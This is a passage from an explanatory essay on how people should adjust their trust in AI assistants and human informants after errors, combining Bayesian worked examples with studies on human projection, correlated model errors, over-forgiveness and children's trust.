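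Vafa and colleagues trained BERT on these judgments, then had it predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs. On average, it predicted a 0.46 probability that a person would change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 0.32 after seeing a right one. These predictions may be too high for random pairs because the training data over-represented pairs that changed people's minds. They also cover changes of any size, so they don't show that people lost more trust after an error than they gained after a success.

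People who follow the graded model would show this gap. Suppose someone trusts a model at 90% in each of two subjects, has ten answers' worth of evidence about each, and thinks the correlation between the subjects is 0.3. A wrong answer in one subject should lower their trust in the other by about 2.5 points. A right answer should raise it by less than 0.3 points, which someone who thinks in whole percentages would report as no change. The greater effect of errors is therefore not, on its own, evidence of the negativity that Koenig and Jaswal suspect in children.

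The pairs of questions that change people's expectations follow a recognisable pattern. BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably affect expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. Subject labels capture only part of the pattern. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, a predictor that used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task identified the pair that changed estimates 69% of the time. BERT, which used the wording of the questions, did so 81% of the time.

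People's generalizations can also be wrong. In some of the pairs, respondents became more confident about the second question after seeing a correct answer to the first, but Llama-2, a model released in 2023, got the second one wrong. It worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of three soccer players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem. Vafa and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failure, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. They do show that two questions that look nearly the same to a person can differ in difficulty for a model.

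Vafa and colleagues also report that where mistakes are costly, people's expectations fit the most capable models worst. The evidence for this is weak. Their measure gives credit for confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and in the strictest setting it counts wrong answers 99 times as heavily. There GPT-4 scored 0.379, hardly lower than the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much weaker model. The measure also penalises justified trust. A person who correctly gives every answer from a 90% reliable model a 90% chance of being right would score only 0.17, while a person who correctly gives 50% to a model that is right half the time would score 0.50. (The researchers report similar results with another measure.)

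### How AI abilities and errors really go together

Vafa and colleagues measured what people expect of language models. Whether those expectations are right depends on how reliability in one subject correlates with reliability in another. The correlation in the formula is across the assistants that the user might be dealing with. A researcher could estimate it by giving many assistants the same tests in two subjects and checking whether those that do well in one do well in the other.

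Across all language models, that correlation is probably high, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. But the user with the wrong deadline already knows they are using, say, one of the leading assistants of 2026, and these differ much less in general ability.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. An assistant's reliability in each subject is the sum of a general level shared by all subjects and a separate part specific to that subject. The separate parts have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the user's trust in the assistant on voting is 80% before the mistake.

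| The assistant could be | Standard deviation of general level | Correlation between subjects | Fall in trust about voting | Fall in trust about spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, old or new | 12 points | 0.8 | 9 points | 7.2 points |
| One of this year's leading models | 3 points | 0.2 | 2.25 points | 0.45 points |

Someone who applied the 0.8 correlation from a table of old and new models' test scores to a leading assistant would let four times too much distrust spread to other subjects. Knowing that the assistant is a good one also makes the initial loss of trust smaller, which further reduces the spread.

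Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to expect that leading assistants' accuracy on voting questions correlates only weakly with their accuracy on other subjects. Claude did much worse than ChatGPT on voting questions in October. The database connection that Anthropic announced that month could greatly improve Claude's answers about deadlines but would not improve its spreadsheet formulas. When assistants perform differently in a subject because they can reach different sources, their performance in that subject is a poor guide to their performance elsewhere. The June test of voting answers can't confirm or refute a low correlation, because averages over all six models don't show whether the models that did best on one kind of question also did best on another.

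Even if the user knew exactly how reliable the assistant was in every subject, a mistake could still be a reason to doubt its next answer. Two assistants might both average 90% on questions that need a web search. One makes its errors at random. The other has a search tool that breaks down one day in ten, and on those days it gets every such question wrong. After an error, the first assistant still has a 90% chance of getting the next question right, but the second will get every other question that needs a search wrong that day, whatever the subject.

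This is a correlation between the errors of one assistant, and it has a different effect from a correlation across assistants. If an assistant is wrong with probability e on each of two questions, and the correlation between the errors is c, then the chance that the second answer is wrong given that the first was wrong is

e + c × (1 − e)

With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the other answer is also wrong is 37%, so one known error would cut trust in that answer from 90% to 63%, a fall of 27 points. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.3 across assistants lowered trust by only 3.6 points. The effect is larger here because the user knows that one answer was wrong, while a single error is only weak evidence of an assistant's reliability. A researcher who reports a correlation of 0.3 between an AI's performance in two subjects needs to make clear whether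 it is a correlation between individual answers or across assistants.

Mistakes about different subjects can have the same cause. If the assistant gave last year's voting deadline because it relied on an old page, it may make the same mistake about a museum's opening hours, a passport fee or a tax threshold. It is much less likely to make it about the year the state first let women vote, even though that question is also about voting. A user who knows the deadline was out of date therefore has more reason to check the passport fee than the year women could first vote.

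## Whether an AI's mistake can be read like a person's

The voter registration deadline is easy to find on the election office's website, so a voter will think badly of a county clerk who gets it wrong. The voter would be more forgiving if the clerk had made a mistake about the rules for citizens living abroad, because good clerks get those wrong too. In both cases, the voter interprets the mistake by considering how hard the question was. That works for an AI assistant only if the questions that are easy for people are also easy for the assistant.

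### Why an easy failure counts against a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, turned this reasoning into a model based on item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate students' proficiency. In the model, a person's chance of success rises with their ability and falls with the task's difficulty. A success is better evidence of high ability if the task was hard, and a failure is better evidence of low ability if the task was easy.

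In the simplest version, the odds of success are e^(ability − difficulty). Suppose, with invented numbers that fit this formula, that an able clerk answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while a less able clerk does so 90% and 8% of the time. The voter starts out thinking the clerk is equally likely to be able or less able.

| What the voter sees | Probability if the clerk is able | Probability if the clerk is less able | Chance that the clerk is able, afterward |
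|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Easy question, wrong | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Hard question, right | 50% | 8% | 86% |
| Hard question, wrong | 50% | 92% | 35% |

The easy failure does the most damage because able clerks almost never fail that way. This isn't true of every easy question. If able and less able clerks misread a date equally often, a misread date is no evidence about ability at all. (The condition that Dreyfuss and Raux print for failures has its inequality the wrong way round, which would make hard failures the more damaging ones. Their predictions need the version in the table.)

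Suppose that a strong AI assistant gets 10% of questions wrong and a weak one 30%, and that neither rate depends on how hard people find the question. Any error is then three times as likely to come from the weak assistant, so it should lower the chance that the assistant is strong from 50% to 25%. A user who reads the error as if a clerk had made it will overreact if the question was easy, lowering the chance to 9%, and underreact if it was hard, lowering it only to 35%.

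Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection*, meaning that people assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. In their model, the difficulty that a user attributes to a task is

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They don't insist that projection is a bias. Most users have only a vague idea of what an AI will find difficult, and human difficulty is a natural starting point. If the user's own impression of AI difficulty is typically off by s, and AI difficulty typically differs from human difficulty by d, the best weight is λ = s² / (s² + d²). A user with a poor sense of the AI should project a lot, unless AI difficulty really does stray far from human difficulty.

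### What people expected of ChatGPT in 2023

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty as the share of online participants who got a question wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, and it failed about one in five whether people found them easy or hard. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in its results.

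The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person had answered a question correctly, and another group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.6 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions, which was too high, and about 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

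The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because participants thought it was better at mathematics than a random person, not because they projected less onto it. Anyone who expects high ability will expect fewer failures on hard questions. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was nearly as gentle as the one for ChatGPT.

Participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a person would do on a hard question, saw how the same one had done on a different question, and revised their prediction. A failure lowered their estimate more when it was on an easy question, which about 9% of people got wrong, than on a hard one, which about 77% got wrong. In the researchers' regression, the drop was larger by about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 points for a person. Both figures may understate projection, because the hard questions that were failed also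 resembled the one participants were predicting.

People also seem to expect an AI to choose as a person would when there is no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what the model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's.

Projection can lead people to give an AI the wrong tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants divide mathematics questions between human test-takers and an AI that was right 66% of the time. The test-takers were right 78% of the time on grade-school questions and 23% of the time on high-school ones, so the best plan was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Someone who projects completely can't settle on that plan, because they would conclude from the AI's advantage on hard questions that it has more ability,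 and so expect it to beat people on easy questions too.

Participants practised on 60 questions, each time seeing how their chosen test-taker or AI had done, before making a final choice. For half of the participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. For the rest, it was a "black box". In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of question, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best plan was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

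The mistake did little harm, since using the AI for everything would lose about 1.2 correct answers out of 20. Calling the AI a black box also lowered people's initial expectations of it, but the difference in over-adoption remained when the researchers adjusted for this. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also reduced over-adoption but didn't lead more people to the best plan, perhaps because participants misjudged how hard the questions were for people.

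Dreyfuss and Raux's last experiment involved a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey picks the closest match from a stock of answers that people have checked, rather than composing its own, so its typical error is a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or which brand of baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but the first could conceivably come from a person who misunderstood the question.

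The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three exchanges in which a chatbot, Dewey, gave useful answers and then two in which its answers were useless. In the useless exchanges, one group saw reasonable misunderstandings, and the other saw unreasonable misunderstandings of the same questions in different words. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the second group. Afterward, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles. Only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second used Dewey within three weeks.

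Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the unreasonable answers were less informative than parents supposed, because Dewey is accurate overall. But the parents hardly knew Dewey, and the experiment didn't compare it with other chatbots. If bad chatbots confuse car seats with baby food much more often than good ones do, the parents were right to trust Dewey less. Still, the errors that reduce trust in a chatbot the most may do the least harm, because any parent will notice that an answer about baby food is useless, while a plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed.

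### Whether human difficulty predicts AI failures in 2026

The August 2023 version of ChatGPT is now outdated, and human difficulty does seem to predict newer models' failures, though only weakly. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. These rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models answered with little reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. Some of the improvement on 0.2% comes from averaging over many models, which removes much of the chance in any one model's results. The best models' results also have little variation to explain, as Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the questions right.

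Other tests suggest that what people find hard is a better guide to which kinds of task are hard for AI than to which questions are hard within one kind. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models, but within a task, the correlation between how hard each item was for people and for models was mostly small. For instance, people were relatively better at addition, and models at fractions. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for a task. A task that takes a person a day is usually harder for an AI than one that takes a minute, but this is little help to a user comparing two questions that would each take a person three minutes.

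The pattern has large exceptions even between broad levels of difficulty. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday computer work. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that take under half an hour. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found correlations of only about 0.24 to 0.30 between the difficulties people and reasoning models had with deliberately confusing code, and no such alignment for models without reasoning training.

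AI models can fail badly at tasks that people find easy, and they can also solve problems that people get wrong. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96.1% of a set of visual puzzles, such as counting shapes or regions. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of that summer, solved 3.5%. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

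When an AI's errors correlate only modestly with human difficulty, a failure on an easy question loses most of its special weight. Suppose that on half of all questions an assistant's errors follow human difficulty, as in the clerk's table. On the other half they are unrelated to it, with error rates of 10% for a strong assistant and 30% for a weak one. The user can't tell which half a question belongs to. On easy questions, the strong assistant will then fail 5.5% of the time and the weak one 20%, so one failure should lower the chance that the assistant is strong from 50% to 22%. That is much closer to the 25% for an AI whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty than to the 9% for the clerk, because most of the easy failures come from the half where human difficulty doesn't matter.

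### Errors on simple diagrams

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that an AI's errors on easy tasks put people off more than its errors on hard ones. The researchers had predicted this difference, which we might expect if people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, and the errors were always on the simplest diagrams or always on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded.

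More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids also averaged less after errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) than after errors on complex ones (25 cents), but that gap could easily be chance. The data are also compatible with a true gap of about 3 cents, which is how much the average bid fell with each two extra errors.

The result is weaker evidence against human projection than it seems, because all the participants saw the same ten diagrams. Those who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams also saw it succeed on the most complex ones. The impressive successes offset the embarrassing failures, and in the simple version of the ability model they do so exactly.

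If the clerk is asked one easy question and one hard one, the chance of failing the easy question and passing the hard one is 0.5% for an able clerk and 0.83% for a less able clerk. The chance of passing the easy one and failing the hard one is 49.5% for the able clerk and 82.5% for the less able one. Both results favor the less able clerk by 5 to 3, so the voter should be 37.5% sure that the clerk is able in either case. With this formula, the number of correct answers matters but not which ones they were. Someone who projected human difficulty completely would therefore have bid the same in both groups. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result, with no second result to offset it, so the two findings are compatible.

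Participants may also have learned the pattern of errors instead of judging the tool's general ability. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid low for those and high for complex ones, and an average over all the bids would hide this. Anthis and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation, although a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's. Trust may depend on whether users can see clearly where a tool fails. Anthis and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with errors that follow a less obvious pattern.

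Difficulty seemed to matter to some people. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them dropped slightly more after errors on simple diagrams than on complex ones. Among those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on simple diagrams led to clearly lower bids than five on complex ones. Perhaps people who follow the news about AI already expect it to fail at easy things. But the researchers found these differences only by searching many comparisons after the main result was negative.

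### Errors that recur and errors that don't

Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues that repeating a question can help catch a machine's errors in a way that wouldn't work with people, because machines don't get tired or frustrated. A user can ask an assistant the same thing in ten separate conversations, but if a voter suspects that a clerk misspoke and asks again, the clerk will remember the first answer and may resent the question.

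Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one conversation and a wrong one in the next. Other errors come back almost every time, for instance because the model learned something false in training or because its search tool keeps finding the same outdated page. Suppose that half of the errors users catch recur on 95% of further attempts, and the other half on 20%. If the user with the wrong deadline asks again in a new conversation and gets the right answer, the chance that the error was of the first kind falls from 50% to 6%. If the answer is wrong again, the chance rises to 83%, and a third wrong answer raises it to 96%.

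Learning that an AI's error was random should not reassure the user much. If the clerk misspoke at the end of a long day, the voter can expect better in the morning, but an assistant that gets a question wrong on 20% of attempts will probably have the same error rate tomorrow. The user can reduce random errors, though not recurring ones, by asking the question several times. At that error rate, if the attempts are independent, most of five answers will be wrong only 6% of the time.

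Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often this happens on hard questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course put questions to several models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer on at least 80% of attempts in about three-quarters of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions it was consistently wrong for everyone who tested it, even though they had written their own prompts. (Usually only two or three people tested each question, and a few of the official answers may themselves be wrong.)

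Repetition therefore separates random errors from recurring ones, but it can't show that a consistent answer is right. Changing the question slightly may expose some errors that exact repetition misses. When Ding reordered the options on 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in every order only 56% of the time. Some of its consistency had come from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

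### Copies and versions

One clerk's mistake is only weak evidence about the clerk at the next desk, who may have been trained differently. But people who use the same version of an AI assistant are using the same model, so what one of them discovers applies to the others, provided that their settings and search results are similar. This makes an AI easier to evaluate than a clerk, because the results of testing one copy also apply to the rest.

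A screenshot of a blunder is poor evidence of an assistant's general reliability, but it can be excellent evidence of how the assistant answers that particular question. If the error recurs, the next person who asks will probably get the same wrong answer. An assistant that keeps giving the wrong deadline can mislead people across the state, while a clerk who has the deadline wrong misleads only the people who come to one counter.

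When the company replaces the model, the old record becomes weaker evidence. In the graded model, the user can represent this by counting each answer from the old version as less than one answer. For example, a user who would start at Beta(9, 1) with any leading assistant might give those answers half weight.

| Record with the old version | Trust before the update | Trust after the update |
|---|---|---|
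| 40 right, 1 wrong | 96% | 95% |
| 5 right, 5 wrong | 70% | 77% |

The update moves trust toward the 90% that the user would give an unfamiliar assistant, so it raises trust in an assistant with a bad record and slightly lowers it in one with a good record. It also makes the user's trust change more with each new result. After the good record, one more error from the old version would have lowered trust by about 2 points, but an error from the new version should lower it by 3. A user who discards the old errors after an update but keeps the old successes is biasing the estimate in the assistant's favour.

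How much weight the old answers deserve depends on how alike the two versions are, and there is little evidence on that. Park and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4 with its successor, Sonnet 4.5. With extended reasoning, the two reached similar accuracy on the Korean questions. But relative to human examinees, reasoning helped Sonnet 4.5 most on the questions that people found hardest, while it helped Sonnet 4 slightly more on the easy ones. If this is typical, a user's estimate of the assistant's overall reliability may remain more accurate after an update than their knowledge of where it tends to fail.

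An update may also fix one mistake and leave similar ones in place. ChatGPT became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". If a later version gets that word right, its spelling may have improved in general, or its training may have covered only that famous example. The user can find out by trying other words. Similarly, if the assistant now gives the correct registration deadline, that is weak evidence that it also has the right deadline for requesting a postal ballot.

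### When one AI's error lowers trust in another

People also carry distrust from one AI system to others. In four experiments in different settings, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people generalized more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. Their paper, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, attributes this to a perception that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found a similar effect when AI failed in government services, and traced it to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. Manoli and colleagues studied misconduct instead of mistakes, and found that misconduct by a named AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but misconduct by a named person didn't make them think worse of people in general.

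If an AI system couldn't learn, that would be a reason to expect it to repeat its error, but not to expect the same error from another company's system. The belief that AI systems are alike is a better reason to expect that, and researchers can check this belief by giving different models the same questions.

The highest figures come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison may not be exact. Forecasts are also a special case, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

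Other studies found lower correlations. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five assistants 500 everyday calculations, and the correlations between their answer patterns ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested newer models on difficult programming tasks. The scores of the top two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, correlated at 0.42. They differed by at least 40 percentage points on 14 of about 100 tasks, with each model ahead on some of them.

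Asking a second model is at least a better check than asking the first one again. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), their errors correlated at about 0.9 between two attempts by the same model and 0.6 between different models. Some pairs of models also fail more similarly than others. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared the failures of 12 models on commonsense questions. The five most similar pairs all came from a cluster of weaker models with publicly available weights, while the five least similar pairs all included Claude Opus 4.7.

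These correlations don't prove that the models share a defect, since some questions are harder for everyone. Giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and gave the same wrong answer on 10, compared with about five expected from their general preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

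People are right that AI systems resemble one another, but this justifies a narrower loss of trust than they show. Suppose that two assistants each get 10% of voting questions wrong and that their errors correlate at 0.4. If the first gives the wrong deadline, the chance that the second does too is 10% + 0.4 × 90%, or 46%. The user should be very wary of the second assistant's answer to that question. But the second assistant still answers 90% of voting questions correctly overall, because its 10% error rate already includes the errors it shares with the first.

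The first assistant's error matters more to someone who doesn't know how reliable any AI is, because they have little other evidence. But they may still lose a good source by generalizing from it. A voter who caught Claude in an error in October 2026 and gave up on all chatbots would have abandoned ChatGPT, which was wrong about voting far less often.

Shared errors also make agreement between assistants weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the two assistants give the same date, and that when both are wrong they make the same mistake 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that the shared answer is wrong would be about 1%. With the correlation of 0.4, it is about 4%. That is still much better than the 10% for one assistant, but adding more models doesn't always help. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while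 the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The vote included weaker models, which often agreed on the same wrong answer.

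## When trust should return and when it returns too soon

People often keep using an assistant after catching it in an error. Someone who doubted every date it gave in September may accept its dates without a thought by November, simply because they have noticed no more errors. The renewed trust is justified if the user has since learned something that makes the next answer more likely to be right. Otherwise, it is *over-forgiveness*, which means keeping or restoring more trust after a mistake than the evidence warrants.

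The passage of time alone isn't evidence that an AI has become more reliable. Unless the company has changed the product, a wrong deadline from the AI is as good a reason for doubt two months later as it was on the day, though the user will remember it less vividly.

### Checked and unchecked answers

The county clerk in the two-type model was 90% likely to be good before giving a wrong deadline, which cut that chance to 31%. Suppose the voter asks five more questions, checks the answers and finds all five correct. Good clerks are right 98% of the time and bad ones 60%, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that the clerk is good by 0.98/0.60, or 1.63. Five correct answers multiply the odds by 11.6, which raises the clerk's chance of being good from 31% to 84%. The voter should then expect the next answer to be right 92% of the time, up from 72% just after the error and close to the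 94% before it.

If the voter doesn't look up the five answers and had no idea beforehand what they should be, the chance that the clerk is good stays at 31%, because the voter can't tell five right answers from three right and two wrong.

Most real cases fall between these. A user who doesn't look anything up will still notice some wrong answers, because they contradict something the user knows or because acting on them causes trouble. If the user would notice a share s of the wrong answers and the source has error rate e, the probability that the user notices nothing wrong with a given answer is 1 − s × e. The table applies this formula to the clerk.

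| Share of wrong answers the voter would notice | Chance that the clerk is good after five answers with no error noticed |
|---|---|
| All | 84% |
| Half | 57% |
| One in ten | 35% |
| None | 31% |

Suppose a voter would notice only one in ten of the clerk's wrong answers. If the voter notices no errors in five answers and counts all five as correct, they end up 84% sure that the clerk is reliable, when the evidence supports only 35%. Users of AI assistants can easily make this mistake, because a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

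Checking answers to easy questions doesn't help much either. If good clerks get such questions right 99% of the time and bad clerks 95%, five correct answers raise the chance that the clerk is good from 31% to only 36%.

In the graded model, recovery takes longer the more reliable the source seemed before the error. Trust starts at a/(a+b), and after one error it returns to that level once the user has confirmed another a/b correct answers. That means nine correct answers for someone who started at 90% trust, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. The number doesn't depend on how much evidence the user began with. A user with little evidence loses more trust after the error, but each correct answer also restores more. Few people will ever check 99 answers, so a user who was nearly certain of an assistant may never have good reason to be as certain again. If the near certainty rested on a long record,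 though, the error reduced it very little.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton gave the best-known description of over-forgiveness in a 2002 talk. A reader finds a newspaper article on a subject they know well to be full of mistakes, then turns to the foreign news and reads it as if the rest of the paper were reliable. Crichton had noticed this with articles about show business. He called it *Gell-Mann amnesia* because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and he admitted using a famous name to make the effect sound more important.

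The same thing could happen with an AI assistant, since users mostly notice errors where they already know the answer. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant 100 questions, ten of them about nursing, and sees that three of those ten answers are wrong. She could judge only those ten, so she should estimate an error rate of about three in ten, but she may remember three mistakes in 100 answers. If the rate is the same for the other 90 answers, she missed about 27 errors.

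Applying the full error rate from an expert's own subject to other subjects could be too harsh. Experts probably ask harder questions about their own subject than about others, and they may count a simplification as an error. A newspaper's science reporter doesn't write the foreign news, so the reader has some reason to judge the two separately.

Crichton's evidence for the effect was his own experience and Gell-Mann's. The experiments with AI bear on it only indirectly, and their results are mixed. In the pilot survey by Vafa and colleagues, people mostly didn't generalize between randomly paired questions, which fits Crichton's description. But in the betting game and the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried some of their trust or distrust from one subject to another, which fits it less well. People in both experiments made their next judgment within minutes, so they had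 little time to forget.

A direct test would let people find an AI's mistake in their own field without being told about it. A day later, researchers would ask how much they trusted the AI's answers in a field they didn't know, and compare their trust with that of people who had seen a correct answer in their own field. Asking everyone whether they remembered the first answer would separate people who had forgotten the mistake from those who remembered it and thought it irrelevant.

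### Children who have only one informant

Some of the clearest over-forgiveness in any experiment comes from 3-year-olds, despite their having enough evidence to stop trusting. In the sticker game run by Jaswal and colleagues, the adult named the wrong one of two cups eight times in a row, and the children could keep any sticker they found. HealthDay's *Young Kids Easily Trust What They're Told* reports that nine of the 16 children who heard the false statements never found a sticker. A child guessing at random would have had a one in 256 chance of missing it every time. Jaswal described the children's trust as a shortcut that saves them from evaluating everything they hear and works because parents and caregivers mostly say what they believe to be true.

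In a second experiment, children who could see and hear the deceptive adult were more likely to be misled than those who could only hear her.

Young children can know that an informant is unreliable and still accept what she tells them. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2014) reports three experiments with 182 children aged 3 and 4. When an informant who had been wrong before was alone, the children accepted her names for new objects. When she and a neutral informant with no track record both offered names, the children preferred the neutral one. But if the neutral informant was available and didn't volunteer a name, the children accepted the inaccurate informant's name instead of asking the neutral one, which would have taken some effort.

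Children may accept a name without believing it. In *The Quest for Truth*, children tested an adult's surprising claim for themselves and so knew it was false. Between 29% and 43% of them still endorsed it when asked, depending on who the experimenter was. Some of the apparent over-forgiveness in naming tasks may therefore be politeness. Politeness is a less convincing explanation of the sticker game, where children lost a sticker by agreeing with the adult.

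Slightly older children adjust their trust much more sensibly. In *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy* (Ronfard and Lane, 2018), 120 children aged 4 to 7 played four rounds of a similar game. On film, a woman looked into two cups and said which one held the sticker. The child chose a cup, and then everyone saw where the sticker was. The woman was wrong once, in the first, second or third round.

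The table compares the children's behavior with the graded model's predictions. The model starts at Beta(1.2, 1), which is just above even odds and equivalent to about two answers' worth of evidence. This starting point was chosen to fit the data, but the same one fits every row fairly well.

| The woman's record so far | What most children did | Trust in the graded model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Followed her | 55% |
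| 1 wrong | Chose the other cup | 38% |
| 1 right, 1 wrong | Split evenly | 52% |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | Followed her | 62% |
| 1 right | Followed her | 69% |
| 2 right | Followed her | 76% |

After one error and two correct answers, the children followed the woman about as often as they had at the start. Whether she erred in the first round or the third made no reliable difference, and the order of the answers doesn't matter in the graded model either. The result also bears on whether children count only errors or weigh them against correct answers, which Pasquini and colleagues couldn't determine. If these children had counted only errors, they would have trusted the woman equally after one error in one answer and after one error in three, but they didn't.

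So their recovered trust was warranted, and it followed answers they had seen confirmed. Age probably explains much of the contrast with the 3-year-olds, but the instructions may also have helped. Ronfard and Lane told the children they could pick a cup other than the one the woman named, to reduce any pressure to agree with her.

### Adults and an informant who is always wrong

Adults can be slower than children to stop trusting someone. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, repeated the game with 66 children aged 4 to 7 and 62 adults, but this time the woman was wrong in all six rounds. Both groups mostly followed her in the first round. After one error, most of the children switched to the other cup. The adults split about evenly after one error and again after two. From the third error on, most of them chose the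 other cup.

Whether this is over-forgiveness depends on what the adults believed at the start. If someone began with 60% trust, based on the equivalent of five answers, their trust would fall to 50% after one error, 43% after two and 38% after three, roughly as the adults' choices did. Ronfard and Lane similarly suggest that because adults have dealt with more people, they expect even a poor informant to be right sometimes and need more evidence to give up that expectation.

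By the end, almost all the adults thought the woman was misleading them on purpose, while about half of the children thought she had made honest mistakes. The adults had better reasons, because someone guessing would be wrong six times in a row in only one game out of 64, and this woman had looked into both cups. The adults also rated her as smarter but less nice than they had at the start.

Distrust is unusually rewarding in these games. When there are only two cups, an informant who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the player can pick the other cup. But a voter who knows that an assistant gave the wrong deadline still doesn't know the right one.

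### People, robots and voice assistants

Young children forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a robot's. In Li and Yow (2024), *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, 120 children in Singapore, aged 3 to 5, watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, either accurately or inaccurately. The same informant then named new objects. The children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate adult. When the informant had been inaccurate, the older children distrusted the robot and the adult alike, but the younger ones distrusted the robot more. According to *Do Children Learn Effectively From Robots?*, the adult had copied the robot's movements, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the adult's being livelier.

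Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found much the same with 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about 4 on average. Each child learned from a voice assistant, a robot or a person that was either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted the voice assistants and robots according to their past accuracy, but trusted even the people who had been wrong.

In both experiments, the younger children were better calibrated about machines than about people. A child who has just heard an adult call familiar things by the wrong names has good reason to doubt the adult's name for something new. The child may suspect that the adult was joking, but might be less likely to suspect this of a robot. The children trusted the voice assistants less after errors even though the assistants could talk, so speech alone doesn't seem to explain why they forgave people more. This fits the finding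 by Jaswal and colleagues that a visible speaker misled children more than a voice did.

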